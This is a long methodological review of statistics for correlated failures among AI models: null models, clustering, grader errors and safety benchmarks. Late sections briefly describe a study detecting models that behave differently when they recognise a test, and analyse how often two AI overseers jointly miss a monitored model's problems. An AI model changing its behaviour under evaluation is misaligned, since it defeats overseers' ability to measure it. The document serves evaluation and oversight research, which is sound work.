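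The most flexible null can explain any pattern of agreement, as the theorem in the first section shows. It gives each item a hidden type that lists exactly which models pass it, and each type is as common as that pattern of results. Once the type is known, every model passes with probability 0 or 1, so the models are trivially independent. This takes at most 2^m types for m models, or about 5 × 10²¹ for 72. Such a null fits perfectly but only restates the results, so a good fit alone is not a reason to accept a null.

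Jo and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators choose the models, questions and a set of reasonable nulls on theoretical grounds, and decide in advance which kinds of agreement count as expected. Evaluators would then compare the results under each null and investigate any disagreement. When Jo and colleagues did this themselves, a two-ability fit to the Hugging Face data separated the models into groups that matched their developers, which they took as evidence of real shared behavior. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or were all alike in ways the difficulty estimates had hidden.

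Comparing a null that ignores item difficulty with one that accounts for it is good practice, but the average results reveal almost nothing about whether models share flaws. On any benchmark with both easy and hard questions, models will on average fail together more often than the first null predicts, and about as often as the second predicts if it estimates difficulty from those same models.

### Difficulty from outside the table

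To test whether models fail together too often overall, an evaluator needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on their results.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) rates each question's difficulty for one model by the share of the study's other three models that answered correctly. This keeps the model's own result from affecting the difficulty score, which is useful when studying one model at a time. To study pairs, an evaluator would leave out both models. But if the models are equally able, the average correlation over all pairs still depends only on how many models fail each item, so it can't distinguish a shared flaw from a hard item. With 72 independent models, leaving out each pair would change the average correlation from −1/71 to about +1/71.

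Another option is to use a separate set of models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge which of two responses is better. On 400 pairs of responses from the RewardBench benchmark, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The average correlation for five smaller open-weight judges was 0.20.

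Hossain and colleagues then adjusted the frontier judges' correlations for item difficulty, which they measured using the open-weight judges. The average correlation across six frontier judges barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, it fell from 0.42 to 0.38.

This is only weak evidence against difficulty as the explanation, because the open-weight judges were a poor measure of what frontier judges find hard. On RewardBench, the correlation between a frontier judge's errors and an open-weight judge's errors averaged only 0.07. Adjusting for a measure that hardly predicts frontier judges' errors can't much change the correlation between two frontier judges' errors.

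Wrong reference labels could also make accurate judges appear to fail together. Suppose 4.5% of the labels are wrong and every judge picks the truly better response on those items. If the judges err independently on 3.7% of the other items, each will score 92%, and their errors will have a correlation of 0.54. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels had little effect on the average correlation, but they report this for the open-weight judges, which were wrong more than a third of the time. Bad labels would account for a much smaller share of those judges' errors.

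Human results give a measure of item difficulty that is more independent of the models. For *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) collected 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, with official error rates based on hundreds of thousands of students. They point out that these rates existed before anyone tested a model on the problems, whereas difficulties fitted to models' answers depend on which models took the test.

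Problems that are hard for people are only somewhat harder for AI models. Students' error rates explained 27% of the variance in the models' average accuracy per problem when the models answered with little or no reasoning, and 18% when they reasoned at length. The number of points examiners assigned to each problem explained less, 15% and 5%.

Adjusting for human difficulty would therefore leave most of the overlap in place. If differences between items gave two independent models an error correlation of 0.25, and human error rates explained 18% of those differences, the correlation would fall only to about 0.21. The rest would include the effects of shared flaws and of anything harder for AI models than for people, such as reading a diagram. Overlap from this extra difficulty counts as excess if the claim is that AI models fail together on problems that people find easy, but not if the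 claim is that particular training data gave several models the same false belief.

### Agreement on the same wrong answer

If ten models fail a question and nine of them choose option B, the question's difficulty can explain the failures but not the agreement on B. A matrix of pass/fail results doesn't record which wrong answer each model gave, so the wrong answers can provide additional evidence.

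*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

The chance baseline for these percentages depends on how many models fail an item. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning in several languages, measures the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option, and gives 0.33 as the value when wrong answers are spread evenly over three options. Random choice produces an average share close to 0.33 only when a great many models fail. If two models fail and choose at random, they agree a third of the time, for a share of 1, and otherwise split, for a share of 0.5, so the average is 0.67. With three failing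 models the average is 0.63, and with only one the share is always 1.

Response biases unrelated to the question can also produce agreement. Gemma 3 270M, a very small model in the *ADAGE* study, chose option D 89.6% of the time. Two models with this bias would agree on most of their wrong answers even if they had not learned the same false information.

A natural null for agreement on wrong answers keeps the pass/fail table and shuffles the wrong answers to each question among the models that failed it. Suppose ten models fail a question, with six choosing B, three choosing C and one choosing D. Then 15 pairs agree on B and 3 agree on C, so 18 of the 45 pairs agree. The shuffle changes which pairs agree, but the total is always 18. This null can therefore show that two particular models agree unusually often, but not that overall agreement is too high. The both-totals null has the same limitation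 for co-failures. A null in which models choose randomly among the three wrong options can test the overall level, because it would produce 15 agreeing pairs on average. But if we reject that null, the reason may be only that B is tempting.

Numerical answers provide more information because their errors have a direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated, and measured the errors in powers of ten. The models tended to miss in the same direction on a given question. If a question were hard only because the answer was uncertain, they would miss by a lot but in different directions. All the models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, and even after removing this trend, two models' average errors on the same questions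 had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69.

Most of the error was specific to the combination of model and question. Asking a model the same question 30 times and combining the answers reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had been equally likely to be too high or too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the answer key and found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the questions. Removing these questions changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%, so mistakes in the key are not the main cause. The models may have learned the same wrong facts from similar text, or the questions' wording may have misled them all, but the answers alone don't show which.

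The evidence is better for differences between pairs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, running each question five times. Among the cases in which at least one of two models was wrong, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. Their null predicts this rate as

expected rate = [p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)] × h,

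where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates. The fraction is the probability that both are wrong, given that at least one is, if they fail independently. The last factor, h, is the average probability that two wrong answers to the same question match, estimated from the other 36 models.

Using h is better than assuming that all wrong options are equally tempting, but the fraction is still calculated as if all questions were equally hard. In the first section's example, each model fails 20% of the items, so the fraction is 0.04/0.36 = 0.11. The real value is 0.08/0.32 = 0.25, and difficulty alone explains the difference. A positive excess under this null is therefore weak evidence of a shared flaw.

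Tieman and Markou's main result relies less on the null, because they asked which pairs of models share more wrong answers than others. They collected the models' responses to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' responses became when a file-compression program compressed them together. They then removed the part of this reduction that the responses' length and mix of characters could explain. Pairs whose responses had less structure in common also gave the same wrong answer less often, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after allowing for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks.

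The correlation weakened to −0.11 when Tieman and Markou measured meaning with a stronger language model. But some models may be more typical than others and so resemble every other model more closely. When they removed these single-model effects from both sides of the comparison, the correlation was about −0.25 with either measure of meaning.

Item difficulty can make all the models fail together, but it doesn't explain why pairs that write alike share more wrong answers than equally accurate pairs that don't. The effect is modest but useful. Tieman and Markou used the measure of writing similarity to choose diverse groups of five models. Majority votes in these groups were wrong on 11.4 of every 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy. The measure doesn't show why two models write alike. They may share a base model or have overlapping training data.

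## When do clusters of models or items reflect more than scoring and shared ancestry?

When many pairs of models fail on similar items, an evaluator may want to sort the models or the items into groups. A clustering algorithm does this by putting together models or items with similar results. But most clustering algorithms return clusters even when the data has no groups.

Suppose the models' overall scores run evenly from 0 to 100. If an analyst asks k-means, a standard algorithm, for two clusters, it will cut the models at 50. Analysts often choose the number of clusters with the silhouette, which compares each model's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

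silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

An average silhouette near 1 indicates compact, well-separated clusters. For the evenly spread scores, the average is 0.63 with two clusters, 0.59 with three, and lower still with more, so the analyst would report two groups. The silhouette is undefined for a single cluster, so comparing averages can never lead the analyst to conclude that there are no groups.

Something similar probably happened when Zhu clustered 409 configurations of recent models. Two clusters fit best under each of three algorithms, with average silhouettes between 0.47 and 0.50. One cluster had 302 mostly older configurations, averaging 13.7 on a general ability index, and the other had 107 newer ones, averaging 37.1. Zhu concluded that the clusters were tiers of overall strength. The agreement between algorithms adds little evidence that the tiers are separate groups, since all three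 would tend to split an even spread of ability in two.

### Testing a cluster against a null

A cluster test compares a fit index for the real table with the same index for random tables from a null model. The analyst must rerun the whole clustering procedure, including the choice of how many clusters to keep, on every random table. Otherwise, the clusters are fitted only to the real table.

The gap statistic compares how tightly the real data cluster with how tightly random points spread evenly over the same range do. In Zhu's data it kept rising as the number of clusters grew, so it didn't favor any number. This is expected when a strong general factor places the models along a narrow band, because cutting a band into more pieces shrinks the clusters faster than cutting up a full box does. A null model that kept the differences in ability would have been a fairer comparison.

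For a result matrix, a common fit index is modularity, which measures how much the passes concentrate in cells whose model and item belong to the same group:

Q = (1/N) × Σ (x_ij − r_i c_j / N), summed over those cells.

As before, x_ij is the result in a cell, r_i and c_j are the model's and item's totals, and N is the number of passes in the table. The subtracted term is the number of passes expected in that cell if passes are distributed in proportion to both totals. An algorithm searches for the groups that maximize Q.

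In the earlier four-by-four table, the expected value for every cell is 2 × 2/8 = 0.5. Grouping models A and B with items 1 and 2, and C and D with items 3 and 4, gives eight passes in eight cells, so Q = (8 − 4)/8 = 0.5. But the best grouping of any table with these totals has a Q of at least 0.31, because the algorithm uses the table to choose its groups and the subtraction corrects only for the passes expected in groups chosen in advance. Against the both-totals null, p is 0.20, the same as with the simpler statistic.

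The baseline can also distort the groups found on benchmarks that models mostly pass. As an earlier example showed, r_i c_j / N can be as high as 1.62 for a strong model and an easy item. A pass in that cell then lowers Q by 0.62/N if the model and item share a group, so maximizing Q favors separating the strongest models from the easiest items. Comparing Q with its values in both-totals random tables keeps the test valid, but the groups may still be distorted. An analyst can reduce this problem by subtracting fitted Rasch probabilities instead, since they never exceed 1.

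### Double dipping

In statistics, double dipping means using the same data to find a cluster and to test it. Suppose 72 models' scores follow a bell curve with no groups, and an analyst splits them into an upper and a lower half, then runs a t-test on the difference. The halves' means will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, which gives a t-value near 11. A value of about 2 is enough for significance, so the false-alarm rate is practically 100%. Shuffling the cluster labels among the models doesn't fix this, because the shuffled groups, unlike the original halves, weren't chosen to have different scores.

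One solution is to rerun the clustering on every random table. Another is to find clusters of models using half of the items and test them on the other half. The null must still keep each model's total score, since a group of strong models will do well on both halves. Near-duplicate items also have to stay in the same half, or the second half will partly repeat the first.

Choosing the algorithm after looking at its output is a milder form of double dipping. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) grouped models by how strongly their errors correlate, using a method that its researchers felt gave "the most informative clusters". They acknowledged that another standard method gave less distinct ones. Several clusters matched developers, such as one containing Anthropic's models. These matches are better evidence because the clustering did not use developers' names.

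The number of clusters can depend heavily on the method. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues reported that 25 models' metaphors about time formed two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 newer models. They found from 4 to 52 clusters, depending on the clustering method and topic. When they instead labeled what each response compared time to, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, with many smaller groups. In responses that Jiang and colleagues shared, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The river metaphor was clearly the most common, but no second cluster was comparable in size.

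Schaeffer and colleagues also compared the similarity between responses with a stricter null, pairs of responses that expressed different ideas about the same prompt. The original study's null used pairs of responses to different prompts, which had a median similarity of 0.11. The stricter null had a median of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of its pairs exceeded the original study's threshold of 0.8. The original study's same-prompt pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so sharing a prompt explains some of their similarity but not all of it.

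### Items that share an answer

In Luo and colleagues' map of BIG-Bench Hard, items cluster by their correct answer. The map comes from a Rasch model with an extra term:

log-odds of a pass = ability of the model + easiness of the item − distance between them.

The distances represent what overall ability and difficulty don't explain. Two items are close if the same models do unexpectedly well or badly on both.

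For each item, Luo and colleagues found the ten nearest items from the same task and calculated the average share, O, that had the same correct answer. N is the average share after they shuffled the correct answers within each task. Their index is

A = (O − N) / (1 − N),

which is 0 if neighbors match no more often than after shuffling and 1 if they always match. In the navigation task, N is about 0.51, so if 98% of neighbors matched, A would be 0.96. That was its value across all the Yes/No items, compared with 0.89 for True/False items and 0.37 for items with letter answers. This isn't double dipping, because the shuffled labels come from the answer key and not from the map.

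Two models show how such clusters arise. On Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth, the model BgGPT passed all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. A model could get either result by always giving the same answer, but in a pass-and-fail table the two look like specialists in different kinds of puzzle.

The shuffle doesn't show why items with the same answer cluster, since they might also differ in content from other items. Luo and colleagues therefore gave 18 models questions from four benchmarks and scored the same prompts in two ways, by the most probable answer letter and by the option whose full text was most probable. Across 17 of the models, A was 0.063 higher with letter scoring than with full-text scoring (95% interval 0.037 to 0.095), so the scoring method accounts for some of the clustering.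 Adding the remaining model, which was very small, increased the difference to 0.091, so a single row can affect the result substantially, as it did for the letter preferences in Ali's study.

Letter habits are only part of the explanation, however. When Luo and colleagues changed which letter went with each option, the models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same letter 19% of the time. The options stayed in the same order, so some models may have kept an option because of its position.

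Response habits have a larger effect on psychological tests. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality and risk tests to 56 models. They attributed 81% to 90% of the differences between models to a tendency to answer in one direction whatever the question, compared with 9% to 16% among people. Clusters of models with similar "personalities" would therefore mostly reflect similar response habits.

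### Removing the effect of the answer

Luo and colleagues next gave each model a separate effect for each correct answer, such as a bonus on "Yes" items, and fitted the map again. The index for Yes/No items fell from 0.96 to 0.37, and to 0.11 when the effects could also differ between tasks. The added effects accounted for most of the clustering by answer.

They also found that adjusting for these effects changes leaderboard ranks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B passed 3,239 items and a fine-tuned version of Phi-3-mini passed 3,253, but on 2,158 items only one of the two was right. Removing the estimated answer contribution moved the Phi model from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. When the answer effects could differ between tasks, the Phi model's adjusted rank was 615th and the DeepSeek model's was 229th.

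These rank changes depend on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to a model's ability and subtracting 1 from all of its answer effects leaves every predicted result the same, so the data can't determine how to divide a score between the two. Luo and colleagues set the zero point by making each model's answer effects average zero over 41 possible answers, weighted equally. Seventeen of those answers are numbers from a single counting task, which has only 250 of the 5,761 items. If they had weighted each answer by its number of items, every model's average answer contribution would have been zero, and removing it would not have changed any ranks.

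The adjustment also failed a check in the experiment with the two scoring methods. The letter-based ranking of 17 models had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from text scoring without letters. Fitting letter effects and leaving them out of the scores lowered that correlation to 0.88. An evaluator can use answer effects to diagnose a cluster, but should be reluctant to treat the adjusted ranking as a better measure of ability.

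### Broken items

An item with a wrong answer key can make weak models pass more often than strong ones. Suppose strong models know the true answer to a four-option question 90% of the time, weak models know it 40% of the time, and both otherwise guess at random. With the correct key, their pass rates are 92.5% and 55%. With a wrong key, a model passes only when it guesses the option marked correct, so the rates become 2.5% and 15%. Several such items will correlate positively with each other and negatively with the rest of the benchmark, and a clustering algorithm may group them as if they required an ability that only weak models have.

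*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used this reversal to find broken items. If one ability explains all the results, models that pass one item should be at least as likely to pass any other item as models that fail it. The paper therefore flagged items with low or negative correlations with the rest, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, 84% of the flagged items had real flaws.

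Grading errors can create clusters of models too. For one GSM8K arithmetic question, the automatic grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Models that write prices with cents will fail such items together, however good they are at arithmetic. Truong and colleagues also noticed that many models favor "All of the above", which was usually correct when it appeared in the MMLU subjects they reviewed. These models may therefore seem unusually strong on hard questions that include that option.

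Evaluators should not automatically remove every flagged item, because a real second ability can also produce low or negative correlations, and removing those items could remove the capability they hope to find. Someone should read the flagged items, and the models' answers where grading is in doubt, then repeat the clustering without the items confirmed to be faulty.

### Related models

Shared ancestry can produce clusters even if every item is sound, because fine-tuned copies of a model have similar rows. Many merged models, which developers make by averaging the parameters of several others, also have similar rows. A cluster of these rows is a family of related models, which may have no distinctive capability beyond what its members inherited.

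Related models also make evidence look stronger than it is. The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would provide the same precision. For n models in families of m, with a correlation of ρ between relatives and none between families, it is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which descend from six models trained from scratch. The families average 3.5 models, so if the correlation ρ between models in a family were 0.8, the 21 models would count as about 21/(1 + 2.5 × 0.8) = 7 independent ones. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models descended from a single Qwen2.5-7B checkpoint, which would count as about 1.2 independent models at the same correlation. The right value of ρ depends on the claim. For claims about clusters, it should be estimated from the results that remain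 after accounting for model ability and item difficulty.

The simplest precaution is to keep one model per family, chosen at random or by a rule set in advance, and check whether the cluster still appears. Repeating this with different members of each family shows whether the result depends on which models were chosen. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes ways to use all the data, such as a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related observations. It also advises limiting conclusions to the models tested when there are very few independent groups.

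A permutation test can also allow for ancestry by shuffling labels among whole families instead of individual models. Suppose an evaluator thinks that a cluster of models reflects training in step-by-step reasoning, which three of six families received. Shuffling the training label among the 21 individual models would count near-copies as separate evidence. There are only C(6,3) = 20 ways to assign the label to three whole families, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.05. The test has little power because there are only six independent cases.

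If training differs within families, the evaluator can instead shuffle labels within each family. With ten families that each contain a base version and a chat version, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements. What a family's members share stays the same in every arrangement, so it can't produce a difference between the two versions.

Shared ancestry is a large-scale problem for the Hugging Face leaderboard that Luo and colleagues used. The leaderboard had 4,576 models when it closed to submissions in March 2025, according to Kearns. Hardy and colleagues estimated that differences between contributors accounted for about 9% of the variance in its benchmark scores, compared with 4% for architecture and 2% for the type of deployment and tuning. The groups that Jo and colleagues found on the same leaderboard also matched developers. Contributors differ in their data and training methods as well as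 in their models' ancestry, and any of these differences could make a contributor's models cluster.

Some structure may remain after accounting for the base model. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model as a common cause of the scores of more than 1,500 models from this leaderboard. It infers a causal chain from general problem-solving to instruction-following to mathematics. The direction of the chain depends on the paper's assumptions, including that scores are linear combinations of a few capabilities.

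Checking whether clusters match known families isn't enough to rule out ancestry. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared models using the probabilities of their one-token answers. A model's nearest neighbor came from the same family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. But the paper's 19 clusters barely matched the families, with an agreement score of 0.023, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Some of the family labels were poor, but the result shows that related models can be close neighbors even when the clusters don't match the families.

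Models can also inherit behavior from training data. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT-generated dialogues. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two models' responses apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. An evaluator who defines families by base model alone would count these two as unrelated, so the record of ancestry should include any model whose outputs developers used for training.

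### What is left to call a capability?

It is reasonable to call a group of items a capability cluster if models from unrelated families do unexpectedly well or badly on those items together, and answer habits and faulty items don't explain it. The items should also have something in common that a person can describe. *ABLE* (2026) provides a possible example by mapping models by their internal processing. Fine-tuned models usually stay near their base model on this map, but some are closer to models from other families with a similar specialization. This suggests that training for a task can outweigh ancestry, but being close on the map doesn't show that the models pass the same items.

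*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) uses data from LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of responses. It represents each developer by its highest-rated model and still finds clusters of developers with similar relative strengths after removing overall strength. Using one model per developer removes most near-copies, but not the effect of training on another developer's outputs. The clusters would still need to be compared with those found in random profiles, since a clustering algorithm would group those profiles too.

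A capability cluster should also predict new results. Luo and colleagues tested their map on 100 models in ten rounds, hiding about a tenth of the results each time. The baseline already accounted for how well each model did on each combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map raised the typical probability assigned to the hidden results from 70.2% to 71.7%, and predictions improved in every round. The map therefore contains information beyond answer habits, but that information could come from shared ancestry, because when the researchers hid one model's result on an item, they could still use its relatives' results on that item.

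A stricter test would hold out whole families and use new items:

1. Find the cluster in one set of families and describe in words what its items have in common.
2. Ask someone who hasn't seen the results to write new items that fit the description, with the correct answers balanced across letters or between "Yes" and "No".
3. Test models from other families on the new items and on the rest of the benchmark.
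4. Predict each model's results on half of the new items, first from its overall ability and answer habits, then with its score on the other half added.

If the cluster reflects a capability, adding that score should improve the predictions. The evaluator should count the families in which predictions improve, not the individual models. If an improvement and a decline were equally likely in each of ten independent families, predictions would improve in at least nine of them only about 1% of the time.

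In the closest example, Zhu predicted scores on four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, without using the target benchmark to estimate the models' abilities. Using three factors instead of one reduced the squared error of linear prediction methods by roughly a sixth. The gain was almost the same with one row per base model, so repeated configurations didn't cause it, although successive releases from the same developer could still have contributed. The three factors made predictions worse with two methods based on decision trees, but the linear methods fitted better overall, so the benchmarks probably carry more information than a single score. This isn't evidence of a separate economic capability, because the gain also appeared for the eight other benchmarks and the economic ones did not form their own factor.

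## What changes when the items are safety tests?

In a safety test, the items are usually harmful requests or misleading questions, and a model passes an item by responding safely. The results form the same kind of matrix as capability test results. But failures are often rare, a missed problem can do more harm than a false alarm, and another AI model usually grades the responses.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed six safety benchmarks. On one of them, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, 19 models scored at least 95%.

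### How many shared failures does a test need?

Suppose two models each fail 10 of 500 prompts, or 2%. If the prompts are equally hard and the models fail independently, the expected number of shared failures is 500 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.2. The model-totals null gives these chances:

| Shared failures | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.06% |
| 4 | 0.002% |

Two shared failures are therefore enough to reject this null at the 0.05 threshold. An evaluator who tests all 2,556 pairs among 72 models with Bonferroni's correction needs four.

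Neither number accounts for differences in difficulty between prompts. If only 50 of the prompts ever cause failures, and each model's ten failures are spread at random among them, the expected number of shared failures is 2. Four shared failures then give p = 0.097 and five give p = 0.018, so the test needs five to reach significance. Identifying those 50 prompts is also hard when nearly every result is a pass.

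The test has little power even if the prompts are equally hard. Suppose the two models fail together on 0.2% of prompts, five times the rate for independent failures. With 500 prompts, the test needs at least two shared failures, which would occur only about 26% of the time. For 80% power, the joint failure rate would have to be about 0.6%, which means the models share 30% of their failures. With 3,000 prompts, the test would need at least four shared failures, but it would detect the 0.2% rate about 85% of the time.

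Finding no shared failures is weak reassurance for the same reason. If two models fail together on 0.6% of prompts, a 500-prompt test still has a 5% chance of finding no shared failures.

Estimating each model's ability doesn't add the missing information. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that two models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% on Anthropic Red Team can differ by nearly five units of estimated ability. That difference is real, since on a 1,000-item test one model would fail 43 items and the other would fail 1. But a model that truly fails 0.3% of prompts has a 20% chance of failing at most one item on a test of that length, so the ranking among the very best models is mostly luck.

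Analysts who fit such models usually remove items on which every AI model got the same result. This does little harm when the aim is to compare abilities. But in a safety test, a prompt that every AI model fails is the most complete shared failure possible, so an evaluator should count those prompts before removing them.

### Choosing the threshold from the costs

The conventional 5% false-alarm rate has no special standing in a safety decision. Suppose one pair of models in ten has a flaw that raises its joint failure rate to 0.2%, and a false alarm costs one unit, such as a day spent reviewing the pair by hand. If a miss costs C units, the average cost per pair is

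0.9 × false-alarm rate + 0.1 × miss rate × C.

For models that each fail about 10 of 500 equally hard prompts, the options are:

| Review a pair if it shares | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost if C = 2 | Cost if C = 10 | Cost if C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any number of failures, even none | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| at least 1 | 18% | 37% | 0.24 | 0.53 | 1.27 |
| at least 2 | 1.5% | 74% | 0.16 | 0.75 | 2.22 |
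| at least 3 | 0.06% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.92 | 2.76 |

At the 0.05 threshold, the evaluator reviews pairs with at least two shared failures, which is the best rule when a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. When a miss is ten times as bad, one shared failure should be enough to prompt a review. When it is more than about 20 times as bad, the evaluator should skip the test and review every pair.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to detect models that change their behavior on part of a test because they recognize it as a test. Their statistic compares a model's passes and failures with what a one-skill null predicts for a model of that ability. They set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models, and called this "a policy choice" about how many models an auditor would re-examine needlessly. The test flagged 90% of runs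 in which they had told a model to be extra cautious on one category of prompts. At these rates, if one model in a hundred behaved this way, only about 8% of the flagged models would be real cases. That is acceptable for choosing which models to re-examine, but not for making public accusations.

The right threshold can also depend on how the results will be used. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) looked for HarmBench items on which OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal estimated ability got different results. Its thresholds came from 5,000 tables simulated from a fitted one-skill model. Of 398 items, 94 passed a 5% threshold for single items, where chance would produce about 20. Only 13 passed a threshold that corrected for testing all the items at once. The 94 are a good starting point for choosing items to read by hand, but a claim that a particular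 item separates the developers should rely on the 13.

Matching models separately on direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text left only one item. This doesn't show that the developers' models are otherwise alike, because the finer matching uses the same items it tests. It can therefore hide real differences between developers, much as item totals can hide a shared flaw.

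### Relying on two overseers

Suppose a developer uses two AI models to check a third, and a problem gets through only if both miss it. The risk is then the joint failure rate, whatever its cause. The developer can estimate this rate by counting joint failures on representative cases, without a null model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple version of this problem, in which two models judge whether the same statements are true. If they wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

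joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate for independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap. The study tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of a dataset and two models. It used the models' text answers and also linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true.

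Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but the joint error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and the joint error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse. Without them, the first probe's joint error rate still fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. The correlation term dropped from 4.9% to 3.8%, while p₁p₂ rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.1%. This reduction in joint errors disappeared when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size.

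Joint error rates ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than checking who made the models. On average, disagreement between the two models revealed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

These models accepted about a fifth of the false statements. When failures are rarer, the same reduction in correlation removes a larger share of the joint failures. If two overseers each fail 2% of the time, p₁p₂ is only 0.04%, and lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the joint failure rate by about a quarter, from 0.75% to 0.55%. Diversity could therefore matter more for accurate overseers, if it lowers their correlation by as much.

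Counting joint errors requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial substitute in pairing each statement with its opposite. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three datasets, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted in their text answers were false. The pairing check could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%.

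The developer needs a null model to explain the joint failure rate or predict it for different cases. Suppose two overseers fail together on 0.4% of test prompts. One explanation is that 10% of the prompts are hard and each overseer independently fails 20% of those. Another is that both always fail on one topic, which makes up 0.4% of the prompts. If every prompt in actual use is hard, the joint failure rate would be 4% under the first explanation and still about 0.4% under the second, unless the topic becomes more common. Replacing one overseer with a model trained on different data might prevent the joint failures under the second explanation but not the first.

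### Failures created by the grader

In most safety benchmarks, an AI grader decides whether each response was safe, and its mistakes can look like flaws the models share. Suppose two models respond safely to all 500 prompts, but a proper refusal of ten of those prompts has to mention something alarming, and the grader mistakes such refusals for failures 80% of the time. Each model will appear to fail about 8 prompts, and the two will share about 6.4 failures, compared with 0.13 under the model-totals null. A null that keeps item totals will account for the overlap by treating those ten prompts as hard, but it won't reveal that the models did nothing wrong.

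Lenient graders cause the opposite problem by hiding failures that models share. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety in conversations, a Gemini grader marked 9.7% of responses to people in crisis as failures, while a Claude grader marked 30.8%. If Claude's verdicts were right and Gemini caught a random third of the failures, Gemini would record only about a tenth of the cases where two models both failed. The Gemini grader also gave its own model's responses an average score of 4.14, while two other graders gave them 3.16. A grader that scores related models too generously can make them look like a cluster of unusually safe models.

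Graders can agree on most responses and still disagree about how common failures are. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed as graders on 94% of safe-or-unsafe verdicts, but switching from GPT-5.2 to Claude raised one model's failure rate from 6.60% to 9.74%, an increase of nearly half. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six graders on about 350 safety prompts and found that agreement was low and varied between criteria.

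Scores for two traits can also correlate because the same grader gave both. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Gemini models. Penalties for sycophancy and untruthfulness correlated at 0.40 across 8,830 results. But the grader gave both scores in a single call, and 94% of the truthfulness penalties were at the lowest possible value. The paper therefore treats the correlation as a pattern in one evaluator's scores, not as independent evidence that sycophantic answers are less accurate.

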